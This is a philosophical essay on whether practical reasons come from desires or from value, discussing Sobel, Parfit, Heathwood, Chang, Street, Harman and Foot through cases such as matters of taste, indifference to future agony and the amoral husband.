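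Ventham accepts that there can be an overall ought, provided it is relative to a large enough set of the person's desires. Overall, the philosopher ought to get up because her work matters more to her than staying in bed. If Beadie also values self-respect and a less cruel world, she ought overall to leave the puppy alone. The theory can therefore account for what most people ought to do overall. But if Beadie wants nothing that would count against cruelty, the theory implies that she ought overall to kick the puppy, and that Beatrice ought overall to starve. Ventham says that we can still condemn such an ought by moral or social standards, though we may have no good way to reason with the person. This does not answer the objection that a wicked desire should not determine what anyone ought to do.

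Ventham also mentions a view on which every reason requires a desire, but the reason's strength depends partly on objective facts about that desire. Beadie's reason to kick the puppy could then be very weak, however much she wanted to. What people ought to do would depend partly on which desires are better than others, as value-based theorists believe. But the view still wouldn't rule out kicking the puppy, because if Beadie has no desire that supports sparing it, she has no reason that could outweigh even a very weak reason to kick it.

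### What would show that an aim is worthless for anyone

The usual examples could separate the two sides more clearly. Rawls's man enjoys counting grass, and pleasure is worth having, so even value-based theorists can allow that he has some reason to do it. If he neither enjoyed counting nor felt drawn to it, he would be much like the man with the radios, and many subjectivists could deny that he has a reason. A better test would be a woman who gets no pleasure from counting grass but feels strongly drawn to it, wants to go on feeling that way and understands all her alternatives. If she wants nothing else, most subjectivists must say that she has decisive reason to spend her life counting, while value-based theorists can say that she has no reason to count at all.

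If people imagined her carefully and still thought she was wasting her life, this would be evidence against subjectivism. Sobel might suspect that they were reacting to how strange her aim is. We could check this by comparing a strange aim that seems worthwhile, such as classifying the mosses on one island for forty years, with a familiar one that does not, such as collecting supermarket loyalty points that nobody will ever redeem. If a life devoted to the mosses seems better spent than one devoted to the points, even when both people are fully informed and have no regrets, then strangeness does not fully explain the reaction. We might still favour the mosses only because most of us happen to care about knowledge. Value-based theorists therefore also need to explain what makes an aim worthless. Their explanation must apply to counting grass but not to chess, and must do more than list what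 most people like.

Behrends's forced choice suggests a test of the value-based view. Suppose the woman has to choose between two equally pointless tasks, and she wants to do only one of them. If she has more reason to choose that one, then wanting something worthless can give a reason. To deny this, value-based theorists would have to find some other difference between the tasks, such as the frustration she would feel while doing the one she didn't want.

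## Matters of taste

People constantly choose between things that seem equally good in themselves, such as chocolate and vanilla ice cream. Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, argues that subjectivism explains our reasons in such cases better than its rivals do. Elsewhere he mentions people who prefer flannel pyjamas to cotton ones, or who find the comedian Dave Chappelle funnier than Chris Rock. As with Ronnie and Bradley, people with opposite tastes have reason to choose differently, if they know what both options are like. Only their likes and dislikes seem to explain why their reasons differ.

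The charge of arbitrariness applies here too, since nobody has a reason to like chocolate more than vanilla. Sobel replies that arbitrariness is a problem only where we are already confident that there is a right answer, which a preference might not match. We are sure that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone likes, so we object to the idea that a god's liking for it could make it right, but we have no such conviction about desserts. If a friend asks Sobel what to bring to dinner and he says that he likes salted caramel, it would be odd for her to answer that his liking is arbitrary and so irrelevant to what she should bring.

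This argument supports only the conclusion that *some* reasons depend on favouring attitudes. But that is enough to refute the strict value-based view, which holds that desires and likings never give anyone a reason.

### Options that leave a person cold

Railton claimed that what is good for a person must be something he would find at least somewhat attractive if he were rational and aware of it. He wrote that denying this would give us "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Sobel agrees, but thinks that too many people reject the claim for it to serve as a premise. Some would say, for example, that knowledge is good even for a person who doesn't find it at all attractive.

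He therefore defends a weaker claim, the "Minimal Resonance Constraint", which covers only things we choose because they please us, such as music, clothes and food. Such an option benefits a person only if she likes it or favours it in some other way, at least when she is rational and aware of what it is like. The constraint counts against Mill's view that the better of two pleasures is the one that nearly all experienced judges prefer. If an experienced whisky drinker dislikes a whisky that the other experts love, she has no reason to drink it for the taste.

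The constraint is very plausible, but it states only a necessary condition, much as oxygen is necessary for a fire without being the fuel. Value-based theorists can accept that a dessert must appeal to someone to benefit her and still hold that the benefit comes from something other than her liking it.

### The reply from pleasure

Objectivists usually trace reasons in matters of taste to pleasure. On this view, someone who orders chocolate has a reason to do so because she will enjoy it more, and enjoyment is worth having. Heathwood adds that this view can explain why people cite their desires when they justify such choices. We want pleasure and have learned what gives it to us, so our preferences are a good guide to what we will enjoy. Her desire for chocolate is then evidence that she has a reason, rather than the source of that reason.

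A few philosophers make a bolder reply. Thomas Nagel wrote that one would have to be "dotty" to think that the value of such personal preferences lies in the things preferred, but Kirwin defends this view in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*. Kirwin argues that value can be independent of us even where people properly respond to it in different ways, as they do with food. Chen (2011), in *Matters of Taste Are Not "Mere Matters of Taste"*, also argues against subjectivism about the taste of food. A realist of this kind might say that chocolate and vanilla are both good and that people differ in which they can appreciate. But someone may taste everything in a flavour that others taste and still dislike it. The realist must then say either that this person has a reason to eat it anyway or that appreciating a flavour includes liking it.

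Whether the more common reply succeeds depends on what pleasure is. If it is a particular sensation, it is hard to find, since Heathwood notices no single feeling that basking in the sun, drinking lemonade, solving a Sudoku and watching a play all produce. Pleasantness might instead be a quality that very different experiences share, as different sounds can all be loud. But some people can't bear the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard and others don't mind it, and it is hard to believe that either group is mistaken about how unpleasant the sound is. A perfume can also become unpleasant after an hour though it smells the same. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, discusses Parfit's similar observation that people who take certain painkilling drugs report that their sensations have not changed but that they no longer dislike them.

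Sobel adds that if pleasure were a sensation, a person might not like it, and she would then seem to have no more reason to seek it than the feeling of pins and needles. These points suggest that an experience is pleasant because of the person's attitude to it. But if that attitude is a desire, value-based theorists who appeal to pleasure seem to be appealing to desire after all.

Scanlon accepted that an experience is pleasant only if the person wants it while she is having it. He suggested that the desire affects the experience, and that the quality of the resulting experience gives her the reason. Sobel objects that she might not like the resulting experience. Suppose that wanting the taste of chocolate adds a warm glow to it, and that she dislikes the glow. If the altered taste still gives her a reason, she has a reason to seek an experience she dislikes. If it gives her a reason only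 when she likes it, her reason depends on her liking the taste and not just on the taste's quality.

### Liking and wanting

Parfit tried to avoid the problem by distinguishing liking from desire. Someone who enjoys cold showers likes a certain sensation. She may also want to be in the state of having a sensation she likes, and Parfit called this further attitude a "meta-hedonic" desire. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, discusses four differences that Parfit saw between the two:

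- Someone who wants to be free of an unpleasant sensation can get what she wants in two ways, by losing the sensation or by ceasing to dislike it. Nothing counts as fulfilling a dislike.
- We can want future or merely possible experiences, but we can like or dislike only sensations we are having now.
- Our likes and dislikes make our conscious states good or bad, whereas our desires do not.
- We can have reasons to want to avoid pain, but we have no reasons to like or dislike the sensations we do.

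Sobel replies that most of these points show only that liking is not a meta-hedonic desire, and it might still be a desire of another kind. Someone who wants to smell a flower can't fulfil that desire by losing it, so not all desires have the feature Parfit described. Some desires might also be only for what a person is feeling now. The third difference assumes what is in dispute, since subjectivists think that desires do make things good. Parfit told Sobel that he had not meant it as an argument. The fourth makes liking similar to the desires subjectivists appeal to, since they already hold that we have no reasons for our most basic desires.

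Sobel also argues that liking is closely tied to preference. If liking a sensation gives a reason, liking it more presumably gives a stronger one. The natural way to find out which of two sensations someone likes more is to let her experience both and ask which she prefers. Roger Crisp objects that a person who feels serious pain for the first time might briefly want it because it is new to her, without enjoying it. Sobel answers that she wants the pain for its novelty, not for how it feels.

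Even if liking is not a desire, it is a way of favouring something. Sobel suggests that Parfit took subjectivism to be a theory about what motivates people, and thought liking need not motivate them. But subjectivists and their critics have mainly disagreed about whether things matter because we favour them. If a liking we have no reason to have can give us a reason, subjectivists are right about at least some cases, whatever we call the attitude. Parfit's better defence is his remark that what is bad about pain is the whole state of having a sensation one dislikes. The reason might then come from that state rather than from the dislike.

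### Heathwood's reconciliation

Heathwood develops this idea, though he doubts that liking is more basic than desire. A person can't like an experience without being aware of it, so liking seems to combine awareness with something else, and he thinks the natural candidate is desire. He therefore accepts that pleasure consists partly in desire, and argues that value-based theorists can accept this too:

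1. Someone has a reason to choose chocolate because she will enjoy it.
2. To enjoy an experience is to have it while wanting to be having it.
3. This desire is still in the future when she chooses, and it is only one part of the enjoyment that gives her the reason.
4. So her reason does not come from a desire in the sense that subjectivism requires.

Anyone who thinks that pleasant experiences share a quality of feeling good can reject step 2. On that theory, even a creature that didn't care about feeling good would have a reason to seek it. Heathwood finds this claim about reasons fairly plausible but rejects the theory on other grounds.

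Heathwood supports the point about time in step 3 by observing that the main arguments for subjectivism, such as Williams's, connect reasons with what could move a person now, and a future desire may not move her now. But he admits that this does not affect subjectivists who reject those arguments, as Sobel does. Some cases also seem not to involve the future. Chang, in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, points out that if I am touching velvet and like how it feels, my present liking seems to give me a reason to go on. A value-based theorist could reasonably reply that what matters is whether I will still like it a moment from now, but then the argument depends on whether subjectivists may count future desires, which is a separate dispute.

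The other half of step 3 does not depend on time. Heathwood compares enjoyment with knowledge. Suppose that knowledge is worth having. Truth is part of knowledge, since nobody can know something false, but it doesn't follow that we have a reason to make things true. Likewise, desire can be part of enjoyment without being a source of reasons. This would also answer the charge of arbitrariness, because the reason comes from the enjoyment, which is good, rather than from the desire, which nobody has a reason to have.

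Sobel thinks this merely repackages subjectivism. The taste of chocolate has no value by itself, and nothing about it calls for us to desire it. Yet the combination of the taste and a desire for it is always good, and the stronger the desire, the better. The obvious explanation is that it is good to get what one favours. Heathwood notes that enjoyment gives a person a reason even if she has no further desire for enjoyment, but subjectivists don't require a further desire either.

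Sobel's strong objection reveals a weakness in the comparison with knowledge. Some knowledge seems more worth having because of what it is about, whereas in matters of taste the value seems to vary only with how much the person likes the experience. Still, Heathwood only needs to show that his position is consistent, and it is. It also differs from subjectivism in what it implies about preferences that don't affect enjoyment. Suppose a woman wants to paint the inside of a wall cavity blue rather than yellow before a builder seals it. She will never see the colour and expects no pleasure from thinking about it. On most subjectivist views she has some reason to choose blue, but on Heathwood's account enjoyment gives her none.

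### Feeling like it

Chang argues that desires can give reasons even when enjoyment does not explain them. She focuses on "affective" desires, which essentially involve feeling attracted to something. Raz and Scanlon think that wanting something involves believing, or at least seeming to see, that there is a reason for it. Chang replies with the example of a diabetic who feels drawn to a piece of chocolate cake. He knows that he dislikes the taste of chocolate and that a single bite would put him into a fatal coma, so he need not be at all inclined to think he has a reason to eat it.

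Chang then points out that Raz and Scanlon allow exceptions for desires of this kind. Raz says that if a pear and a banana are equally acceptable and someone wants the banana, it would be irrational to take the pear. Scanlon allows that when he walks to work by one route because he "feels like it", this may be a reason, though a trivial one. Chang thinks these exceptions undermine the rule. Her own example resembles the puzzle of the donkey between two identical bales of hay. If the donkey feels like eating the bale on the left, that seems to justify going left, and going right would be puzzling. He might enjoy the left bale more, but since the bales are identical, any extra enjoyment would have to come from his feeling like eating that one. Even if he would enjoy both equally, Chang thinks, his feeling like it can still give him a reason.

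Chang concludes that any desire involving felt attraction can give a reason, however trivial or important its object. She also thinks that other reasons come from the value of things, so she holds a mixed view of the kind Behrends calls source hybridism.

Her argument is weakest where she moves from ties to desires in general. A value-based theorist might say that going right would be inconsistent, like ignoring one's own plan, but would not be a failure to respond to a reason. Even if the whim does give a reason, it may do so only when nothing else settles the matter. We could test this by making the right-hand bale slightly fresher. If a strong enough whim could still justify going left, though the donkey would enjoy the fresher bale more, then feeling like doing something can count as a reason even when there is no tie. If even the smallest advantage makes it right to ignore the whim,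 then the whim only breaks ties.

It is also unclear why felt attraction should matter. In *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, Shaw (2021) doubts that these experiences matter because of how they feel, and looks to their function instead. If Shaw is right, Chang may have identified the desires that provide reasons without correctly explaining why they do.

### Are tastes special?

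Subjectivists hope to generalise from tastes to all other reasons. Sobel's argument relies less on the simplicity of having a single source than on the idea behind his defence of idealisation, that desires have authority when they respond to what their objects are really like. He adds that this authority is most obvious in matters of taste because we can easily find out what the objects are like. Anyone can try both ice creams, for example, whereas few people can try both of two careers. If he is right, the difference between tastes and other preferences is how much we know about their objects, and well-informed desires should have the same authority everywhere.

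Defenders of the mixed view can explain the same cases differently. In their view, preferences settle which ice cream to choose because nothing more important is at stake. When some options are better than others regardless of what anyone wants, a preference may count for less or for nothing.

These explanations make different predictions about people who know their options well but are choosing between things that seem unequal in worth. The man who counts blades of grass is one such person. On Sobel's explanation, the man's preference for counting should seem as authoritative as a preference for chocolate. It does not seem so to many people, though Sobel suspects that they fail to imagine the man properly.

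A more ordinary case would make that suspicion easier to check, such as a man who has spent ten years restoring old clocks and another ten watching repeats of game shows. He knows both lives thoroughly, would enjoy them equally from now on and prefers the game shows. Tastes are probably special if people who imagine this carefully still think that something favours the clocks despite his preference, and more likely to be typical if they come to see his choice as no different from choosing an ice cream.

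## Indifference to one's own future agony

Nobody needs a reason to like chocolate, and nobody needs a reason to hate being in agony. Yet Parfit thought that agony refutes subjectivism. He argued in *On What Matters* roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid future agony, and to try to avoid it if they can.
2. Someone might have no present desire, even after ideal deliberation, that avoiding it would serve.
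3. If subjectivism is true, this person has no reason now to avoid it.
4. So subjectivism is false.

Sobel notes that Parfit called only this one of his arguments against subjectivism "decisive". It is harder to resist than the objection about morality. Many subjectivists are willing to say that Liz, who cares nothing for other people, has no reason to be moral, but few want to say that someone has no reason to avoid her own agony.

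*Beyond Objectivism and Subjectivism* calls the person in premise 2 Agatha. She knows all the facts and reasons faultlessly, but has no desire to avoid future agony. The essay accepts Parfit's argument but, like Chang, holds that some desires do give reasons, such as a deep desire to run a marathon for its own sake. So even if the argument works, it shows only that some reasons do not come from desires.

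### Why the agony must be in the future

Parfit accepted that a sensation is agony only if the person who has it strongly dislikes it. A person in agony therefore wants it to end, and subjectivists can easily explain why she has a reason to end it. But she can know that she will be in agony next year and not care about it now. If only present desires give reasons, she has no reason to do anything about that agony until it begins.

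The argument therefore depends on excluding future desires. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, built this exclusion into his definition of desire-based theories, which mentions only a person's *present* desires and what informed deliberation would motivate her to do. Sobel suspects that Parfit had Williams's internalism in mind, since a desire that someone doesn't have yet can't explain what she does today. Still, the definition was fair to most subjectivists of the time. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, counts Williams, Frankfurt, Schroeder and Street among those who consider only present desires.

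Subjectivists who idealise might hope that Agatha would care if she knew vividly enough what agony is like. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, wrote of pain that people foresee but do not "fore-feel", and a vivid impression of the pain would probably make most real people like this care. But Sobel grants that it might not work in every possible case. Even if human psychology guaranteed that it would work for us, subjectivism is meant to apply to any creature that has reasons, and one with a different psychology might remain indifferent.

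Wessels (2017), in *Warum das Vermeiden von Schmerzen zählt*, denies that Agatha is possible. Her argument adapts one by Christoph Fehige. First, to imagine a conscious state fully, vividly and correctly is to be in a state that feels the same, so fully imagining a pain hurts. Second, a desire is a disposition to feel something, so if fully imagining an outcome would distress someone, she already wants to avoid it, even if she never imagines it. Wessels concludes that, because of the nature of imagination and desire, everyone, including Agatha, already wants to avoid their own future pain.

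The second step is doubtful. If imagining next year's toothache hurts, I may want to stop imagining it, but it doesn't follow that I want anything about next year. The argument may also prove too much, because the two steps apply equally to other people's pain. Fehige originally used them to conclude that everyone wants everyone else to be happy. If so, a torturer already wants his victim not to suffer. Readers who find that unbelievable have reason to doubt the conclusion about Agatha too.

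### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Parfit had earlier described, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man who cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays, to which he is indifferent. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes the passage. The man would choose severe pain next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He has no theory about Tuesdays that would explain this, and Parfit says that the indifference "is a bare fact." When Tuesday comes, he cares about what is happening to him in the normal way, so the pain will be as bad for him as for anyone.

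If only present desires count, on Monday the man has most reason to choose the severe pain, unless something else he wants counts against it. Street accepts this result in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). According to Shemmer, Street thinks nearly all of us want to avoid pain or to be happy later, and we wrongly assume everyone must have a reason to do so. If we managed to imagine a consistent person who had no such desire, we would stop thinking he was making a mistake.

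Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, describes two ways Street fills in the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight. On other days he plots to move his suffering to Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plot. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, and we may wonder whether his earlier selves are wronging that person. In the other, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday pains even on Tuesdays. Perhaps some odd evolutionary history has left him detached from pain one day in seven, like a monk walking calmly over hot coals. His preference seems sensible, since he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays.

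Chappell objects that Indy's preference responds to how pain feels rather than to the date. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. A test of indifference to the date alone requires someone whose pains would feel the same on any day. Chappell therefore imagines a machine that will make Indy suffer either intensely on Tuesday or moderately on Wednesday. If necessary, it will make him believe that Tuesday is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems sensible.

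Chappell is right that Street's example of Indy changes Parfit's case. Parfit stipulated that his man cares about Tuesday's pain while he is having it, but Indy doesn't mind it even then. By Street's own account of pain, what Indy feels on Tuesdays may therefore not be pain at all.

The version in which preferences change at midnight is closer to Parfit's. It lets Street offer a different defence, that we object to the man's choice because one self is being cruel to another, not because he is overlooking a reason. But it seems more natural to call him foolish than cruel, and he seems foolish because the victim is himself. Street can still consistently insist that he has no reason to choose Wednesday, but describing the man in full has not made this easier to believe.

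### Whether the indifference is incoherent

Michael Smith thinks subjectivists can criticise the man without claiming that anything is worth wanting. The man draws an arbitrary line between Tuesday and the other days, and his desires are less coherent and unified than those of someone who cares equally about every day. If ideal deliberation makes desires more coherent, it would remove his indifference.

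Parfit replied that a preference between two things is arbitrary only when nothing about them gives us a reason to have it. To call the man's preference arbitrary, we have to claim that the fact that an ordeal will happen on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less. Preferring the milder of two pains also draws a distinction, and to explain why that preference isn't arbitrary, we have to claim that being less painful *is* a reason to mind an ordeal less. Both are claims about reasons that the object of a desire provides, and subjectivists deny that such reasons exist.

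Parfit seems right about arbitrariness. The man could state his policy as a simple rule: have as little pain as possible on every day but Tuesday. The rule contains an exception, but so does the policy of someone who likes fish only on Fridays, and we don't think ideal deliberation would change her preference. The Tuesday exception seems worse because pain matters on Tuesdays too, which is the claim Smith hoped to avoid.

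Smith's more ambitious argument starts from the idea that a rational person has two capacities, to believe things for reasons and to get what she wants. These can conflict, as when a desire distorts someone's beliefs in wishful thinking. Smith argues that they fit together fully only in someone who strongly wants not to interfere with her own or anyone else's exercise of them, now or in the future, and wants to help ensure that everyone has them. Agony prevents people from thinking clearly and pursuing their aims, and Smith suggests that this may be what distinguishes it from mere pain. Anyone with a fully coherent mind would therefore want to avoid future agony in order to preserve these capacities.

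Parfit answers that ideal deliberation can't require people to want particular things, "except perhaps for the few desires without which we could not even be agents". Smith replies that Parfit has confused what subjectivists assume with what they can derive. They can't assume that everyone has reason to avoid agony, but they may discover that this follows from a requirement of coherence.

Smith's reply is fair, but his derivation has weaknesses. It isn't clear why coherence requires someone to protect capacities that she will exercise next year, or that others will, rather than just to use her own well now. The derivation also gives the wrong explanation of why she has reason to avoid agony. Suppose that a drug would leave a patient as unable to think or act as agony would, but without pain. On Smith's argument she would have the same reason to avoid the drug as the agony, yet the agony seems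 much worse. Finally, the argument doesn't cover pains short of agony, so it gives the man no reason to avoid a bad but bearable headache next Tuesday.

Julia Markovits appeals to morality instead. If her Kantian argument shows that anyone who values anything must value people as such, then they must presumably value the person who will suffer on Tuesday. But people are much surer that they have reason to avoid agony than of any argument like this.

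### Sobel's Reasons Transfer Principle

Sobel accepts that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony and thinks subjectivists can explain it by adding what he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle:

*If someone will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about that she gets it.*

On Tuesday, the man will hate the severe pain and so will have a reason to be free of it. According to the principle, this gives him a reason on Monday to choose Wednesday, even though he doesn't yet care about the pain.

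Sobel argues that subjectivists can apply this principle even to someone whose present desires don't support it, because no subjectivist makes every principle depend on the agent's approval. If desires gave reasons only to people who wanted them to, subjectivism itself would be false of everyone else. Many subjectivists also think that what a person would want after ideal deliberation determines her reasons, even if she doesn't care about that. Like the rule to take the means to one's ends, the principle helps people get whatever they will want, so it gives no guidance to someone who will never care about anything. A rule to help those in distress, by contrast, would apply to people whatever they wanted.

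Parfit suggested in conversation that a procedural requirement can restrict what goes into deliberation but not what comes out. On this view, the transfer principle is not procedural, because it requires a person to end up caring about her later concerns. Sobel replies that everyone counts the requirement that preferences be transitive as procedural, even though it restricts what comes out of deliberation. It requires someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water to prefer tea to water.

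These replies show that subjectivists may adopt the principle, but not that it is true. Shemmer objects that Sobel's defence is circular. Sobel says that following the principle serves a person's concerns, but it serves her *later* concerns, and the dispute is about whether those count now. Sobel adds that people exist over time, so a later desire belongs to the agent just as much as a present one. Shemmer answers that a person's birthday in ten years' time is also hers, but that gives her no reason to celebrate it today. He grants that it would be equally circular to argue against Sobel by assuming that only present concerns matter.

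Thomas Nagel raised a related difficulty in *The Possibility of Altruism*. If an agent's reasons can depend on desires she doesn't have now, why can't they depend on other people's desires? Sobel replies that the agent's later desires are her own, unlike other people's. This is a reasonable answer for a subjectivist, who must already distinguish the agent's desires from those of others.

### Abandoned wishes and future vices

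If future desires matter now, perhaps past ones should too. Parfit imagined having spent fifty years working to save Venice, then losing all interest in the city. Wessels cites this case because Parfit would seem to have no reason to keep giving money, although he had always wanted Venice to survive whether or not he went on caring. Sobel considers a man of fifty who wanted as a child to drive a fire engine at that age. He replies that the transfer principle gives a person reasons now only on the basis of reasons they will have when the time comes. If the man has no reason at fifty to drive the fire engine, the principle gave him no reason earlier.

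Sobel notes that perhaps only desires about the present moment give reasons, which would explain why the man's childhood wish gives him none. Shemmer finds this restriction implausible because most of what we want for its own sake lies in the future, such as going dancing tonight. Sobel can defend the transfer principle without the restriction, but he would then need another explanation of why abandoned wishes give no reasons.

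Future desires that conflict with present ones are a more serious problem. Wessels describes Fehige's example of someone who can decide now whether the text of *Hamlet* survives. He wants it to survive but knows that he will soon wish, for the rest of his life, that it didn't exist. The transfer principle seems to give him a reason to destroy it. Or suppose a gentle woman learns that an illness will make her want to torture people. The principle seems to give her a reason to start collecting torture equipment, though she would do better to lock it away.

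Sobel sets such cases aside and admits that they need more discussion. He could say that her reason to prepare for torture is real but that her present horror of cruelty outweighs it. This reply fails if the later desire will be stronger and last longer. He also can't say that a later desire gives no reason when it conflicts with present values, because the reason to avoid agony doesn't depend on present values in this way. Suppose the woman is so disgusted by the person she will become that she wants that person to suffer. Parfit would say that she still has a reason to spare herself the agony, and Sobel has accepted that claim.

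Sobel mentions a narrower principle that transfers only reasons to avoid agony. It would answer Parfit and avoid the trouble with torture and *Hamlet*. But Sobel thinks that if it is true, something more general must explain it. The obvious explanation, which a subjectivist can't give, is that agony is worth avoiding whatever one wants now.

### Desires that pass for caring

Shemmer thinks that future reasons only sometimes have authority over us. He begins with a careless young hiker who jumps between rocks at the edge of a cliff and says he couldn't care less about spending his life in a wheelchair. Such people may be wrong about what they care about. Temptation, anger and pressure from friends can make a passing desire seem like something that matters deeply to us, which Shemmer calls "the guise of caring". More thought may not help, because we start from a mistaken idea of what is important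 to us.

Shemmer gives the example of Ilya, a twenty-year-old about to go on a two-week road trip. Ilya knows that his friends will urge him to drive too fast, and that he will then underestimate how much he cares about not having an accident. He therefore decides in advance to treat future agony as an important reason, and to make this policy hard to overturn. Shemmer compares this policy to a constitution that can be changed only by a two-thirds majority, which gives each vote for change three-quarters of its usual value. Ilya similarly gives less weight to his wish to please his friends.

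The policy makes sense for Ilya because it protects something he cares about now. It also explains why we often think we should resist a present desire for the sake of the future, without giving future desires any authority. But it doesn't give Agatha a reason to avoid future agony, because she has no hidden concern for it to protect. Shemmer would deny that she must have such a reason, since people give the future very different weights and we don't usually call them irrational. This is good evidence that no single weight is correct, but much weaker evidence that someone may give her own agony no weight at all, which premise 1 denies.

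### Giving up the name

Sobel says that if Parfit was right and nobody who accepts the transfer principle counts as a subjectivist, subjectivists should "get over the loss of the label". On their view, every reason still comes ultimately from something a person cares about at some time without having a reason to care about it. Parfit mentioned theories that give equal weight to desires at all times, but said only that they were very different from the ones he was attacking.

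The fallback is a problem for anyone who became a subjectivist because of Williams. They will want a person's reasons to be able to move her now, and Agatha's later hatred of pain may not. Sobel answers with Korsgaard's point that we must first decide what sound deliberation includes. If it includes the transfer principle, Agatha would be moved after deliberating soundly. But Williams required sound deliberation to start only from a person's existing motives, and deliberation that includes the transfer principle would not.

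Those who never relied on Williams can accept the fallback and keep most of what they wanted. The fallback also leaves Sobel surprisingly close to Parfit, who likewise traced the badness of agony to a dislike we have no reason to have. The remaining question is whether all later attitudes give us reasons now, or only those about agony.

We could try to settle this by comparing Agatha's agony next year with an oak in a town she never visits. Today she doesn't care about either. Next year she will want the oak gone as strongly as she will want the agony to stop, and she will know exactly what the oak is like, but she won't be distressed if it is still standing. Today she could prevent the agony or have the oak cut down, with the same small effort. If people who think carefully about both choices judge that she has an equally good reason to do either, that supports Sobel's principle. If they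 judge that she has no reason to do either, that supports Street. If they judge that only the agony gives her a reason, Parfit has the better explanation, unless Sobel can explain why the wish about the oak doesn't count without relying on the claim that pain matters more than trees.

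## Morality and the cares of other people

Agatha is indifferent to her own future agony, but she will mind it when it comes. Williams's cruel husband may never mind how he treats his wife, because she is the one who suffers. If we tell him he has a reason to treat her better, he replies that he doesn't care. He is not mistaken about the facts, and being kinder wouldn't help him get anything else he wants. Williams accepted that this man has no reason to change. Most people find that hard to believe, and Sobel thinks morality provides the most compelling case against subjectivism.

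### Three claims in conflict

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of the ethical theory written since the 1940s to a conflict between three claims:

1. Some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever she wants.
2. If an act is wrong for someone, she has a reason not to do it.
3. Someone has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve some desire of hers.

The first claim implies that the husband's cruelty is wrong even though he doesn't care, and the second implies that he therefore has a reason to stop. But stopping wouldn't serve anything he wants, so the third claim implies that he has no such reason.

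The three claims conflict only if a man like the husband could exist. Schroeder hopes that every moral agent has some desire that supports moral reasons, and Smith hopes that ideal deliberation would give everyone the same desires. If either is right, all three claims might be true, at least if "desire" includes the desires a person would have after deliberating. Anyone who thinks such a man could exist has to give up one of the claims.

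Value-based theorists give up the third claim. They say his wife's misery is a reason for him to stop, whatever he wants. This preserves what most people believe about morality, which is a large part of the view's appeal. Subjectivists have to give up the first or the second.

### Harman and Mackie

Gilbert Harman gives up the first claim, at least for judgements about what someone ought to do. *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (Harman 2015), a translation of a paper he published in English in 1975, describes a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated. The man has learned since childhood to respect the "family" and despise everyone else, and his job is to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Our moral arguments would only make him laugh. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that killing Ortcutt is wrong *of him*. Saying so would imply that he has reasons not to do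 it, and Harman assumes that such reasons must come from the man's own goals, desires or intentions. We can still call him a criminal, and even call the killing wrong.

Harman's evidence is how these judgements sound. He finds it odd, and somehow too weak, to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews. He thinks this is because we assume that moral considerations could not have moved Hitler, not because the crime was so enormous. He compares Hitler with Stalin as an admirer might picture him, foreseeing millions of deaths and going ahead in anguish to prevent something worse. It doesn't sound odd to say that it was wrong of this Stalin to go ahead, though he too killed millions. But the imagined Stalin is also much less wicked than Hitler. The judgement about Hitler may sound weak only because it understates how wicked he was, which would not make it false.

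Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, holds that a moral demand applies to someone only if she accepts it, or fails to accept it only because of ignorance, poor reasoning or a defect such as irrationality. Legal demands, by contrast, can apply to people who have no compelling reason to comply. Harman thinks some professional criminals kill without qualms and are neither ignorant nor irrational, so the moral demand not to kill doesn't apply to them. On this view, the more completely someone rejects morality, the fewer of its demands apply to him. Harman can say that we may still condemn and resist such people, but most of us also think that they ought not to act as they do.

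J. L. Mackie's rejection of the first claim is more sweeping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism*, he denied that any "categorically imperative element is objectively valid". On the usual reading, Mackie thought that moral obligations, if there were any, would have to be objectively prescriptive. Some interpreters take this to mean that obligations would give people reasons regardless of what they wanted, and others that obligations would necessarily motivate people. Since Mackie thought nothing is objectively prescriptive, he would have to conclude that there are no moral obligations. Neither the husband nor anyone else would then be doing anything wrong. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* rejects this reading because Mackie never explicitly says that moral values must be objective to exist at all.

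If being prescriptive means giving reasons, the argument usually attributed to Mackie relies on the second claim. If an act can be wrong for someone who has no reason to avoid it, a lack of reasons would not show that nothing is wrong.

### Foot on morality and etiquette

Philippa Foot gave up the second claim. Her paper *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) begins with two uses of "should". Suppose we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train, because we think he is going home. If we learn that he is going elsewhere, we take the advice back. But we don't take back a moral "should" when we learn that someone doesn't care about morality. This seems to support Kant's view that moral requirements are categorical.

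Foot points out that rules of etiquette work in the same way. The rule that a third-person invitation should get a third-person reply applies even to someone who thinks it is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room won't take it back when he learns that the member is about to resign. Yet few people think that such rules automatically give everyone a reason to obey them. So a "should" can apply to someone regardless of what he wants without giving him a reason to act.

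Foot challenges her opponents to explain why the moral "should" is different. She argues that a man who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency", since he never accepted the rules he breaks. She thinks he need not be irrational either, because irrational people defeat their own purposes and a villain may achieve his. She suspects we feel that we simply *have to* be moral because our elders taught us morality so strictly. People may feel bound by morality when nothing binds them, just as they can feel as if they are falling without believing they are moving downwards.

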